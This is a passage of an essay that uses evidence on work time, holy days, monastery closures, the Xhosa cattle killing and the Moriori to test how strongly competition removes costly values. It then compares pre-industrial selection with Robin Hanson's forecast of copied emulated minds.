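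Bhui and colleagues mainly studied whether markets make people work longer. Men whose work was entirely commercial worked 10 to 15 hours a week more than men who did no commercial work, while women's hours hardly differed. Adding 14 industrialised countries gave a similar result. The Efe of central Africa, the nearest to full-time foragers in the sample, worked the second least. The differences between societies were large, and the study cannot show that markets caused the longer hours. But its results make it hard to argue that people have leisure only when they are rich, since men in the richest societies tended to have less of it.

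### The Agta

Comparing different peoples mixes the effect of farming with their other differences. Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019), in *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta hunter-gatherers*, partly avoided this problem by studying a single people, the Agta of the northern Philippines, who live in small camps. People in some camps live almost entirely by fishing, hunting and gathering, while those in others spend up to 80 per cent of their working time outside the camp on other jobs, mostly farm labour.

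The researchers visited ten camps and, four times a day, recorded what everyone was doing. They sorted activities into work outside the camp, household chores, childcare and leisure, which included talking, resting, playing and daytime sleep. Adults spent about 35 per cent of daylight hours on leisure. With twelve hours of daylight, that leaves about 55 hours a week for work, chores and childcare together, close to the figures for the eight societies above.

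Camps that did more farm work had less leisure. A camp that did 80 per cent of its outside work in farming and similar jobs would have about 15 percentage points less leisure than one that only foraged. For women the difference was 22 points, or more than two and a half hours a day. For men there was no clear difference. These figures are rough because there were only ten camps, and camps near farms may have differed from the others in ways besides their work.

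The Agta are also an imperfect model of the first farmers. Few of them own rice fields, so most of their farm work is for other people. The foraging camps also depend on trade with farmers. Agta sell or trade about half of their meat and fish, and a kilogram of meat trades for about 1.4 kilograms of rice, which has about two and a half times as many calories. Without this trade, the foragers would probably have to work longer.

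### Holy days and the working year in England

The medieval English Church told people to rest on Sundays and on some 40 to 50 feast days a year, although the list varied from place to place. A year with 45 feasts had about 268 working days. A day labourer lost his wage on each feast, and a statute of 1402 forbade employers to pay him for it. If he could have found work on all 45 days, he would have earned about 17 per cent more.

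A family that ignored the feasts would have grown 1.7 to 3.4 per cent faster per generation than its neighbours, based on the English estimates of how population responded to income. That advantage would have taken at least 3,000 years to make the custom rare. In practice, church courts could punish people who worked on feast days, and a labourer needed an employer willing to hire him on those days.

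People may not have worked on all the days the Church allowed. Few employers recorded how many days a labourer worked in a year, so economic historians usually infer the number by comparing annual and daily wages. Suppose a farmer pays a live-in servant 60 shillings a year and provides food and lodging worth another 90, for a total of 150 shillings, or 1,800 pence. A day labourer who feeds himself and earns 8 pence a day must work 225 days to earn as much. If men could move freely between the two kinds of job, neither should have paid much more than the other over a year, so labourers probably worked about 225 days.

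This estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. If the servant's food and lodging were worth only 60 shillings, the labourer would have worked 180 days. If labourers insisted on earning a tenth more than servants to make up for the risk of finding no work, the original figures would imply 248 days.

Gregory Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf (1998) used this method in *Work in Progress? The Industrious Revolution* and found only a gradual increase. Their estimates rise from roughly 260 days of work a year in the late sixteenth century to 280 in 1771 and about 300 in the 1860s.

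In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019) collected men's annual wages from 1260 to 1850. They argue that the usual assumption of a fixed working year, often 250 days, overstates the days worked in the Middle Ages and understates them in the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse and colleagues use this series when they allow days worked to vary, and their wage and income figures imply that labourers worked about a third fewer days in 1440 than in 1270.

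Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf (2011), in *Was there an 'industrious revolution' before the industrial revolution?*, asked how many days a labourer needed to work to buy his family a fixed basket of basic goods. By Clark's figures, the same amount of wheat took twice as many days to earn in 1650 as in 1400. Allen and Weisdorf compared the days needed with other estimates of the days people worked, and found that rural labourers lengthened their working year twice, both times because of hardship. Labourers in towns later worked more days than the basket required, which gave them money for other goods.

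These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Allen and Weisdorf calculate how much work a family needed, which equals the work it did only if it wanted nothing beyond the basket. The wage comparison measures days of hired work. A medieval labourer with a few acres might work 150 days for a farmer and another 100 for himself, so a low figure does not mean he was otherwise idle. His landless grandson would work more days for wages even if his total work were the same. Servants were also mostly young and single, so their pay may not reflect what a married man earned.

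Work records provide a check independent of wages. The historian Ian Blanchard found that English miners worked in the mines about 165 days a year in 1433, 180 in 1536 and 260 by 1578. Many miners also farmed, so these figures have the same weakness as the wage comparison, but they suggest that the increase was not only a product of the wage method. In 1433, miners worked about 100 fewer days in the mines than the Church calendar allowed.

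### Why people did not work more

Free days are evidence of a value only if people could have used them productively and preferred to rest. There are several other possibilities.

The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that many people ate too little to work longer. He estimated that in France around 1790, the poorest tenth of the labour force lacked the energy for regular work, and the next tenth could manage less than three hours of light work a day. In England, he thought, about 3 per cent could not work at all, and the rest of the poorest fifth had enough energy for about six hours of light work. These figures depend on uncertain estimates of how much food each country produced and how families shared it. Even if Fogel was right, most of the labour force had enough to eat for a full day's work.

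English labourers seem to have worked fewer days after the Black Death, although they could buy far more food. When wages fell in the sixteenth century, they worked more, although they could afford less food for each day of work. If hunger had limited their work, they should have done the opposite. Hunger may well have kept the poorest from working, but it cannot explain this pattern.

Foragers also use little energy getting food compared with the energy the food provides. Kraft and colleagues estimate that the Hadza and Tsimane gain between 5 and 16 calories for every calorie they spend on subsistence. An extra hour of work would therefore bring in several times the energy it used, unless that hour was far less productive than average.

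Fatigue is harder to rule out, because a well-fed person still needs to recover from digging or chopping. Bhui and colleagues found that men who produced mainly for themselves worked shorter hours than commercial workers but may have used as much energy or more. Bhui suggests in an MIT Sloan article that the toll of heavy labour on men's bodies may explain their shorter hours. Gurven, Jaeggi and colleagues found in *Physical Activity and Modernization among Bolivian Amerindians* (2013) that Tsimane physical activity levels were mostly similar to those of hunter-gatherers and farmers. This similarity might reflect a common limit on how hard people can work. However, the comparison covered only a few populations, and people with similar needs might choose similar effort without being near any limit.

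Farming also has busy and slack seasons, so a labourer who rested in January may have had nothing useful to do, although threshing grain and mending hedges filled part of the winter. But slack seasons don't explain all the free days, because many feast days fell during harvest. Henry VIII's government abolished most of these harvest feasts in 1536, complaining that they encouraged idleness and left crops to spoil.

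The clearest evidence against a purely seasonal explanation comes from London. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth used testimony from criminal trials, in which witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing at the time of the crime. He found that around 1760 Londoners were much less likely to work on Mondays than on other weekdays, a habit they called keeping Saint Monday. Seasons affect all weekdays alike, so the day off was a custom. By 1800 it had largely disappeared. According to figures from Voth cited by Bhui and colleagues, London men's work rose from about 2,300 to 3,300 hours a year over the Industrial Revolution.

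A third possibility is that people rested because more work would have produced little. On crowded land, a fifth weeding adds less to the harvest than the first, so it may not be worth the effort. But the Black Death left more land for each survivor and made an extra day's work more valuable, as the rise in wages shows. If low returns had been the main reason for rest, free days should have become less common after the plague.

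The response to the plague therefore fits a preference for rest better than any of these alternatives. People who could earn the same living in fewer days took part of their gain as free time. But this also supports Hanson's view of wealth, because they took the most leisure when they were best off and gave up much of it when they became poorer. Even so, labourers in the late sixteenth century, many of them very poor, had about 100 days a year without hired work, including Sundays.

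Such rest reduced the number of people's descendants less if they gave it up when their children needed food. The Russian economist Aleksandr Chayanov compared peasant households in Volokolamsk, a district near Moscow, around 1910. Each worker put in about 100 days a year in households with few dependants per worker, and about 160 in households with many. The workers with fewer dependants evidently had enough food and enough to do to work longer. However, Russian villages often redistributed fields by household size, so larger families might have had more land. In that case, low returns to extra work on smaller holdings could explain part of the difference.

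Parents who rest only when everyone has eaten lose few children by resting. The Agta seem less flexible about leisure, because adults with and without small children had similar amounts of it. Mothers of children under two worked less outside the camp and spent more time on childcare, but rested about as much as others.

Free time may also have helped people build up knowledge over generations. Kraft and colleagues note that humans are the only primates that can go days without looking for food, because they share what others bring home. They argue that time in camp let people learn from one another. Agta adults spent 72 per cent of their leisure close to at least one other adult, and about half of these contacts were with non-relatives. But this doesn't show that they learned from each other, and nobody has measured whether Agta who rest more raise more children or find more food.

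### Farmers who displaced foragers

The spread of farming is the strongest historical case for the dream-time argument. Farming began independently in several parts of the world from about 12,500 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago it had replaced foraging as the main way of life. On the traditional account, farmers worked more and ate worse than foragers, but had more children and took over the foragers' land. Wu accepts this account and explains it with his two-sector model, in which a better way of producing food leaves a larger population with fewer luxuries, including leisure.

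Skeletons support the claim about diet and health. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA would predict. This helps account for genetic differences between farmers and foragers, who came from different populations. Relative to the foragers before them, early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than expected. Both poor diet and disease in crowded villages could stunt children.

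Ancient DNA also shows that in much of Europe, farming spread mainly because farmers moved. They reached Greece from Anatolia around 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Selina Brace and colleagues, 2019) found that Britain's first farmers descended mostly from people from the Aegean and had little ancestry from local foragers, except in western Scotland. In Denmark, Morten Allentoft and colleagues (2024) found that farmers replaced the foragers within a few generations, around 3900 BC.

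Elsewhere foragers took up farming themselves or joined farming communities. Michal Feldman and colleagues (2019) found that the first farmers of central Anatolia descended mostly from foragers who had lived there before. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) found that the share of forager ancestry among farmers in Hungary, Germany and Spain rose over the millennia after farming arrived. Foragers must have survived nearby and had children with farmers during that time.

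A small share of forager ancestry does not prove that farmers killed or starved the foragers. Farmland supports far more people than hunting grounds do. If 5,000 foragers peacefully joined 95,000 farmers, the merged population's descendants would have, on average, only 5 per cent forager ancestry. In that case the foragers' way of life would have disappeared because they abandoned it.

Differences in fertility could have been large enough to displace foragers quickly. Kraft and colleagues report that Tsimane women have an average of 9.1 children and Hadza women 6.2. If the same proportion survived in both groups, foragers like the Hadza would fall from half of the population to 1% in about 300 years. Early farmers' advantage was probably smaller, because more of their children would have died. Among the Agta, child mortality is higher in the more settled and agricultural camps, but Abigail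 Page and colleagues (2016) found that settled mothers' higher fertility more than made up for this.

Local replacement could therefore be fast, but the whole process was slow. Farmers took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain, and some foragers continued to live beside them for a long time. Farmers were living in what is now northern Germany more than a thousand years before farming reached Denmark, where people had plenty of fish, shellfish and seals. Foraging lasted longest where farming offered the least advantage, and a few groups, such as the Hadza, still forage.

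The foragers' defeat supports Hanson's claim that competition favours people who leave more descendants, even if they live worse. It is weaker evidence that competition removes a taste for leisure. Whatever their attitude to work, farmers had crops and herds, and foragers without seed could not have matched the farmers' numbers by working longer. Isolating the effect of a taste for leisure would require comparing peoples who got their food by the same methods but valued leisure differently.

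Farmers also may not have worked more than foragers. In Kraft and colleagues' sample, foragers spent an average of 4.5 hours a day on subsistence and horticulturalists, who grow crops in small plots without ploughs, spent 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hours varied much more within each group, from 2.6 to 7.0 for foragers and from 1.8 to 8.5 for horticulturalists. The horticulturalists produced more food in that time, about 7,500 calories a day compared with 3,100 for foragers. If early farming was similar, farming populations could have outgrown foraging ones without farmers giving up any rest.

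These results seem to conflict with those for the Agta, but the Agta worked mainly in other people's wet rice fields, which need far more labour than a forest garden. Modern horticulturalists also have steel axes and machetes. Nobody can observe how many hours the first farmers or the foragers of their time worked, but the farmers cleared land with stone tools and must have needed longer for the same plot. The foragers may have had richer hunting grounds than the Hadza have now.

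Later farmers kept some leisure. Medieval English villagers had Sundays and feast days thousands of years after farming reached Britain, and by the fifteenth century many labourers seem to have taken far more time off than the Church required. Farming had spread partly because farmers outbred their rivals, but its success had not required them to work every day they could.

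## Costly practices that disappeared, and what ended them

Tithes, monasteries and holy days lasted for centuries, which is largely why historians know so much about them. A custom that ruined its followers within two generations, in a village where nobody could write, would have left almost no evidence. A list of long-lived customs therefore makes selection look weaker than it was, an error called survivorship bias.

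The replacement formula shows roughly how large the error could be. Suppose half of a population starts out with each of four customs, whose selection disadvantages are 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 per cent per generation. After a thousand years, 49, 40 and 11 per cent of people still keep the first three, but only about one person in 7,500 keeps the fourth. A historian who knew only the three customs still common would calculate an average disadvantage of 2 per cent, when the true average was 6.5 per cent.

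Looking for customs that failed corrects only part of this error, because the failures we know about are also unrepresentative. Officials who close a monastery list its land and silver, but nobody records it when households stop killing a pig for the saint. Known cases therefore include too many practices that governments ended and too few that slowly declined. We cannot use them to estimate how often each kind of ending happened, but they can show whether a particular practice ended because of its cost.

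### The Tang emperor and the monasteries

Buddhist monasteries had existed in China for about five centuries when Emperor Wuzong of the Tang dynasty began a campaign against them in 842, which peaked in 845. According to *Buddhism in Late Tang*, his officials demolished 4,600 monasteries, temples and shrines or turned them into public buildings, and did much the same to 40,000 smaller places of worship. They made 250,000 monks and nuns return to lay life and pay taxes, added 150,000 monastery dependants to the census lists, and confiscated several million acres. A Tang compilation cited in *Clash and Collapse* gives the number of monks and nuns as 265,000.

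Wuzong needed revenue because a war against the Uyghurs had nearly bankrupted the state. His minister Li Deyu had been complaining about the monasteries for two decades. In 824 Li wrote that households with three sons were sending one to a monastery to escape forced labour and shelter their property from tax, and that the emperor stood to lose 60,000 labourers in one region alone. Like the Tibetan parents who avoided splitting a herd, these families had a practical use for a monk, and the monasteries may have cost them less than they cost the treasury.

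They were also a modest burden on the country. The census of 755 had counted about 53 million people, so 265,000 monks and nuns were about half a per cent of the population. UC San Diego (2013) repeats a claim that untaxed monasteries held about 40 per cent of China's land, but the amount confiscated makes this doubtful. If officials took five million acres and that was 40 per cent of the total, China would have had only a quarter of an acre per person, which is too little to live on.

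Wuzong had religious as well as financial motives. He was a devoted Daoist, keenly interested in elixirs of immortality, and he wanted to weaken rival religions. He died in 846, and his successor soon let monasteries reopen. Three other Chinese emperors suppressed Buddhism between the fifth and tenth centuries, and it recovered each time.

Christianity did much worse. Wuzong banned it along with two other religions that had come from Persia, and in the 980s a monk returning from China reported that its Christians had almost disappeared. Buddhism had a very large lay following that could supply new monks once the state allowed it, whereas Christianity in China had few followers outside foreign communities. A practice's chance of coming back seems to have depended more on lay support than on how costly it was.

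### Henry VIII and the monasteries

England had 825 monasteries, convents and friaries when Henry VIII's government surveyed their income in 1535, and monks had lived in the country for over nine hundred years. Between 1536 and 1540 Parliament transferred all their property to the Crown. Henry at first meant to keep the land and collect the rents. He soon began selling it, usually for twenty times its annual income, to pay for a war with France (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015, *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*).

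The monasteries probably owned less than the third of England that historians often say they did, because that figure seems to include the land of cathedrals and parish churches. They also did not spend all of their income on religion, since their tenants and servants lived off the same land.

Henry closed the monasteries more for their land than to let monks and nuns have children. Wuzong had ordered his monks and nuns to marry, but an English act of 1539 upheld vows of chastity, and former monks and nuns could not legally marry until 1549, after Henry's death. The closures therefore did little to increase births in the first decade.

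The war brought England little lasting gain. Henry captured the port of Boulogne in 1544, and his son's government sold it back to France six years later. Henry's Catholic daughter Mary refounded a few monasteries in the 1550s, but her sister Elizabeth closed them. Monastic communities did not return in large numbers until the 1790s, when monks and nuns fled the French Revolution. By then England was much richer, so their return fits Hanson's view that wealth allows people to hold costly values, although greater religious tolerance explains it at least as well.

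### The Reformation in Germany

In Germany preachers attacked monastic life before most princes closed the monasteries. Martin Luther taught that people reached salvation through faith and did not need monks' prayers or indulgences, and he reduced the seven sacraments to two. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, interpret the Reformation as the arrival of a competitor that offered ordinary believers salvation for less than the Catholic Church did. Princes, who had relied on the Church to make their rule legitimate, could now rely on Protestant theologians instead and keep much of the Church's wealth.

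The Church had a great deal of wealth to take. In the duchy of Württemberg, for example, it controlled about a third of the farmland. Cantoni and colleagues traced 3,094 monasteries and counted how many lay within 25 kilometres of each of more than 2,200 German towns. Between 1517 and 1600, the number fell by over two-thirds around towns whose rulers became Protestant and by much less around Catholic towns.

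Some of the money went to pastors, schools and the poor, as the reformers had wanted, and some paid pensions to former monks. But rulers enriched themselves substantially in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories in the study. In Hesse the ruler took 40 per cent of the monasteries' wealth, and by 1565 his income from their land made up a seventh of state revenue. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery into his summer residence and another into a home for his brother.

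University graduates' careers changed too. Before the Reformation, about 57 per cent took a first job in the Church. Afterwards, that share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points more among graduates of Protestant universities than among those of Catholic ones. At Protestant universities, theology's share of degrees dropped from around 10 per cent to under 2. These changes freed educated people for other work, but many of them went to work for the princes. The careers data cover only about a third of graduates and stop at 1550.

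The researchers also counted new buildings to see what else the money paid for. They compared Protestant with Catholic territories, allowing for how much each had built before the Reformation. Between 1550 and 1599, Protestant territories started about 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than this comparison would predict. The average territory had started 2.2 per decade before the Reformation. About half of the extra buildings were palaces or government offices. After allowing for earlier building, the researchers found no clear evidence that Protestant territories had cut church building more than Catholic ones. Because a palace and a customs house each count as one building, these figures can't be used to tell whether total spending on display rose or fell.

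Military building did not increase, which suggests that rulers were not spending the money on fortresses and arsenals. They could still have spent it on soldiers' pay, which a list of buildings would not show. If they spent most of it on palaces, one costly taste had replaced another, and the new one belonged to comfortable elites of the kind Hanson allows for.

The timing of monastery closures sometimes depended on who ruled. Joachim I of Brandenburg, a strict Catholic, made his son sign a promise to remain Catholic. After Joachim died in 1535, the son broke his promise, and monasteries soon began to close much faster. The same thing happened in Württemberg in 1534 and the duchy of Saxony in 1539, when Protestant rulers replaced Catholic ones. Nothing suggests that the monasteries had become a heavier burden in those years.

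### The Xhosa cattle killing

The Xhosa cattle killing in what is now South Africa ended because it caused sudden, ruinous losses. In April 1856 a girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse reported that strangers had given her a message from the ancestors. The Xhosa were to kill all their cattle, destroy their grain and plant nothing. The dead would then rise, and new herds and full grain pits would appear. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, accepted the prophecy.

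The historian Jeff Peires estimates that about 85 per cent of adult men obeyed. They killed some 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death. The last date on which believers expected the dead to rise passed in February 1857, less than a year after the first message.

The sacrifice looked smaller to the Xhosa who made it than it does to us. They had lost a long war against the British in 1853, and a cattle disease from Europe had since killed more than 100,000 of their animals. A man who expected his herd to die anyway gave up less by killing it. The idea was also not entirely new, since an earlier prophet had told people to kill some of their cattle.

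Hunger alone could not have removed the belief so quickly. If the famine had reduced the number of believers by 40 per cent and spared everyone who refused to kill their cattle, believers would still have made up 77 per cent of the survivors. The actual difference in deaths was smaller, because starving neighbours raided the unbelievers' food. People gave up the belief mainly because everyone could see that what had been promised for a particular day had not happened, although many at first blamed the neighbours who had kept their cattle.

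Few costly practices are as easy to test as the cattle killing, which depended on a prediction that the dead would return by a set date. A village that gives a feast for its saint expects no such result. The cattle killing shows that people near subsistence can adopt a disastrous value very quickly, but also that such a value may not last a year. It is therefore evidence of a limit on how costly a practice can be, though tithes, monasteries and pig festivals all fall far below that limit.

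Outsiders benefited most. The British governor, Sir George Grey, sent many of the hungry to work for settlers in the Cape Colony and gave much of the emptied land to white farmers. The Xhosa never again killed their cattle on this scale, but in the 1920s followers of another prophet in the same region killed their pigs because they expected Black Americans to arrive and free them.

### The conquest of the Moriori

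The Moriori, a Polynesian people, lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. According to their traditions, an ancestor named Nunuku forbade killing after a period of feuds, probably in the sixteenth century. Men could still settle quarrels by fighting with thin staffs, but they had to stop as soon as one of them bled.

For some three hundred years this law probably did the Moriori no harm, because they had no foreign enemies to defend against. It may even have spared them the heavy losses that feuding clans suffered in New Guinea. A historian who visited in 1834 would have found no disadvantage in it.

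In November and December 1835, about 900 people from two Māori groups, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship with guns, clubs and axes. The Moriori numbered about 1,650. At a council, some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders insisted on keeping Nunuku's law, and the Moriori offered to share the islands. The newcomers killed between 200 and 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive. Disease and slavery had killed far more of them than the first attack, and their captors did not allow Moriori to marry one another.

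This was direct competition between groups, and the pacifist group lost nearly everything. It is less clear how much pacifism contributed to the defeat. The invaders had left their homeland under pressure from other Māori with muskets, and armed and experienced groups across New Zealand lost their land in those years. Resistance might have helped, since the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers, but they had no guns and little immunity to introduced diseases.

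The value itself survived conquest. Moriori descendants still honour Nunuku's law and have publicly renewed it in recent years. They do so in a rich country whose police and courts protect them, so Hanson could fairly count this as another value that wealth sustains.

### Which endings were competition?

Competition removes a practice when its cost allows people without it to replace, outgrow or win over those who keep it. The table shows what each practice cost and how it ended.

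| Practice | Visible cost | How long it had lasted | Main cause of its end | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monasteries in Tang China | About 0.5% of people | Some 500 years | Seizure by the emperor | Yes, from 846 |
| English monasteries | Part of the Church's third of the land | Over 900 years | Seizure by the Crown | Briefly in the 1550s, then from the 1790s |
| Monasteries in Protestant Germany | Part of the Church's land, a third of farmland in Württemberg | Up to 800 years | New beliefs and seizure by princes | Rarely before the 1800s |
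| Xhosa cattle killing | Most cattle and grain | Under a year | Failed prophecy and hunger | Not on that scale |
| Moriori ban on killing | No armed defence | About 300 years | Conquest | Descendants still honour it |

The Moriori case is the clearest example, because a group without the practice took the land of a group that had it. The Xhosa case partly qualifies, because the losses made people take notice, and neighbours who had refused to kill their cattle were evidence that the prophecy was wrong. But the cattle-killing ended mostly because the prophecy failed.

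The seizures in China and England are much weaker evidence of selection against monasteries. Rulers took monastic wealth because it was large and its owners could not defend it, which is little evidence of whether monasteries were a waste. Philip IV of France seized the property of Jews in 1306 and of the Knights Templar, who ran a bank as well as a religious order, in 1307, but this does not show that moneylending was a non-adaptive value. Endowments of land helped monasteries survive for centuries by paying for monks when gifts ran short, but they also gave rulers something to seize, whereas a village feast left nothing to confiscate because the food was eaten.

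A defender of Hanson could reply that fiscal rivalry between states is a form of competition. If Levine and Modica are right about war, a king who spends monastic rents on soldiers should defeat one who leaves them to the monks. European history gives this only mixed support. Sweden's king seized Church property from 1527, and the country became a great power in the following century. But Spain kept its monasteries and was still the strongest power in sixteenth-century Europe, and France kept its own until 1790. Catholic kings could also tax the clergy without closing monasteries. If monasteries were a military handicap, other advantages outweighed it for two and a half centuries.

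The German case supports Hanson somewhat better, because millions of people left Catholicism for Protestantism, which demanded less of them. Catholic rulers felt the pressure too, and construction in Catholic areas bordering Protestant ones came to resemble the Protestant pattern more than it did in Catholic areas further away. However, people chose between the two faiths mainly by what they believed about God and what their prince allowed. Nobody has shown that Protestantism spread because Protestants raised more surviving children. Protestantism also failed to displace Catholicism. By 1600 the share of theology degrees at Catholic universities had returned to its old level, and much of Germany is Catholic today.

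### What England gained from monastic land

If monasteries were a serious burden, people should have been better off without them. England has the best evidence, because Henry's survey recorded which manors belonged to monasteries. Heldring and colleagues used it to separate the parishes where a monastery had owned land, roughly a third of about 15,000, from the rest. They compared the two groups in later centuries, allowing for each parish's size, county and taxable wealth in 1525. They also checked that the two groups had grown at similar rates before the closures.

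| Outcome | Difference in former monastic parishes | Average parish |
|---|---|---|
| Had a textile mill in 1838 | 1 percentage point more | 4% |
| Men working in agriculture in 1831 | 3 points fewer | 62% |
| Parliament enclosed common land, 1750–1840 | 8 points more | 37% |
| Members of the gentry in 1700 | 0.2 more | 0.7 |

Former monastic parishes also had higher wheat yields and more agricultural patents. They were about 25 per cent more likely to have a textile mill, but the absolute difference is small. If the closures caused all of it, they put textile mills in about 50 parishes that would otherwise have had none. The result is also less certain when the researchers compare each parish with its own past. For the fifteenth century they had to use water mills, many of which ground grain, as a stand-in for textile mills.

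Heldring and colleagues explain the later success of monastic parishes through land tenure, with little role for religion. Monasteries could not legally sell their land, so it could not pass to people who would have farmed it better. They had also bargained harder than other landlords after the Black Death and granted fewer permanent tenancies at fixed rents. In a sample of 2,136 monastic tenancies, only 13 per cent were of this kind, compared with about a third of land in England generally. With fewer such tenancies in place, the people who bought monastic land could change how it was used more easily than other landowners could.

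The study provides very little evidence about the cost of prayer or celibacy. It compares parishes where monasteries owned land with parishes where they did not, and the monks who lived on the rent were often far away. If closing the monasteries freed labour or raised the birth rate across England, both groups of parishes would have benefited, and the comparison would miss it. It would also miss any national loss, such as less help for the poor. Three centuries passed between the closures and the count of mills, and the researchers accept that some other change in that time could explain part of the difference.

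The early gains went mainly to landowners. Between 1436 and 1688, the gentry's share of England's land rose from a quarter to nearly a half, while the combined share of Church and Crown fell from 25–35 per cent to 5–10 per cent. Labourers in former monastic parishes may have found more work outside farming by 1831, but the study did not measure whether their families ate better or raised more children than labourers' families elsewhere.

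## How pre-industrial competition differs from the competition Hanson foresees

Hanson expects future employers to copy workers almost at will, which would change many of the conditions that made selection slow before 1800. A medieval landlord whose labourers insisted on keeping a saint's day had to find others nearby who would work, and raising a new labourer took about fifteen years.

### Copied minds

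Hanson gives his fullest account of this competition in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls this model an em (short for emulation), and it has the person's memories and habits. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. All the copies of one human form a clan, and Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans.

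Easy copying pushes wages down. Hanson estimates that once firms have scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He told Gizmodo that the pay for a job must cover the em's hardware, its share of the training costs, and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete. Copies of one trained em can fill every vacancy, so a second good candidate is enough to stop the first from charging much more.

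Ems work perhaps twelve hours a day, as they experience time. They are poor in that they earn little more than it costs to run them, but they need not suffer hunger or sickness. A typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every few weeks. In more recent posts, Hanson applies much of this reasoning to human-level AI of any kind and calls both "digital minds".

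### What sets the speed of selection

| | Poor farming societies | Hanson's ems |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a generation | About 25 years | Not fixed, since copying can happen at any time |
| How faithfully values pass on | Loosely, since children also learn from priests and neighbours | Exactly, at the moment of copying |
| Variety among competitors | Often low within a region | About 1,000 leading clans, plus tweaked versions |
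| Entry of cheaper rivals | Slow, because of land, law and the time it takes to raise a child | Fast, wherever there is spare hardware |
| Protection by agreement | Churches, rulers and neighbours enforced customs | Would need limits on copying almost everywhere |

At a selection disadvantage of 5 per cent, a practice takes 90 generations to fall from 50 per cent of a population to 1 per cent. That is about 2,200 years if a generation lasts 25 years, and 90 years if it lasts one year. The one-year generation is only an illustration, because it is unclear what would count as a generation of ems. If a generation is the time the economy takes to double, say a month, 90 generations take seven and a half years. If a generation is a day, because employers decide every day which ems to copy, 90 generations take about three months.

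A faster pace does not help selection if the era is also shorter. Extrapolating from earlier eras, Hanson suggests that the em era might last only a year or two. Two years of monthly doublings would make 24 generations, compared with about forty for the French tithe. A practice that started with half of the population would still be followed by 23 per cent after those 24 generations.

However, s itself would probably be much larger among ems. An English family that paid no tithe would have grown only 1 to 2 per cent faster per generation, because births and deaths responded weakly to income. Employers respond far more strongly to price. Suppose two clans do equally good work, but one charges 5 per cent more because its members hold a weekly festival. An employer who wants ten thousand copies has no reason to hire any from the more expensive clan, so in that job s is close to 100 per cent.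 This is the best reason to think the historical record understates future pressure.

The clan could instead accept the market wage and pay for its festival out of what is left after paying for hardware. Hanson's estimate allows for this, since if wages were four times the cost of hardware and utilities, up to three-quarters of an em's pay could go on other things, including training. An English labourer in 1650 earned a similar multiple of what kept one man fit for work, although he also had a family to feed. But the ems' margin exists only while good rivals are scarce, and it would shrink as firms scanned more people.

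Exact copying also makes selection more efficient, because a newly copied em has no childhood in which a priest or neighbour might change its mind. Selection through births works only to the extent that children follow their parents. If half of all children instead learned a custom from a randomly chosen adult, a 5 per cent disadvantage would take about 180 generations to have the effect it otherwise has in 90.

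Exact copying also protects a value that its holders want to keep. Many of the orphans the Shakers raised left the sect, but every copy of a devout em starts out as devout as the original. Experience could change the copies later, though a clan could then make new ones from an early version. As long as the clan found enough work, it could keep observing its saint's day indefinitely.

Selection also requires competitors who lack the custom, and a firm choosing whom to scan could search billions of people for them. If one person in a thousand cared nothing for art or rest, about eight million such people would be alive today. The firm could start with them, whereas in a farming society such rare people would need many generations to become common. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) similarly asks why employers would not mostly copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, in which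 case ems would be far more like robots than Hanson describes.

Hanson expects less change because he thinks brains are too complex to redesign. Engineers might weaken some inclinations, such as those for art, sex or parenting, but he doubts that ems would completely lose any major human capacity. Values may also come with useful skills. If the best available engineer loves music, a firm that copies her copies that love too. But once someone scans an equally good engineer who would rather work, firms could copy that engineer instead.

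### Celibacy, monuments, ritual and rest among ems

Celibacy was the costly value that most clearly reduced births before 1800, but it would not put an em at a disadvantage. Ems do not need sex or children to multiply, so a celibate worker could have a million copies. Hanson suggests that some ems might suppress sexual desire, as eunuchs did. Parenthood would become a disadvantage, because a clan whose members took years off to raise children would lose work to clans whose members did not.

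Display might survive because many copies can benefit from the same work. Hanson expects the ems' physical cities to look harsh and functional, but their virtual surroundings to be spectacularly beautiful. Once somebody had designed a virtual cathedral, a million ems could visit it with little extra labour. He also expects clans to pay for young members to do impressive things that many other copies can brag about. If a feat took ten years of work and a million copies could brag about it, that would be about five minutes of work per copy.

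Hanson predicts more ritual and religion than rich societies have today, perhaps with more group singing. He reasons that productive people tend to be religious, and that poverty pushes people back towards farmers' values. He also expects firms to copy whole teams together and, in many jobs, to end or retire them together. A village household could benefit itself and harm its neighbours by withholding its pig, but a team member who will be copied only if the whole team does well has less to gain by shirking. Teams might therefore keep up demanding rituals more easily than villages did, provided the rituals made them work better.

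Rest is more vulnerable to competition among ems than it was in pre-industrial societies. Each medieval labourer had to rest individually, and a twelve-hour working day leaves some free time. Hanson expects ems to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that begin the day fresh and end or retire when it is over. If one em rests for a day and then makes a hundred copies that each work for eight hours, a single day of rest supports 800 hours of work.

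Hanson's forecast is thus far from a world with no costly practices. But several of the practices he expects to last would use few of ems' resources or would help them work, so their survival would not show that competition tolerates costly values.

### Cultural drift

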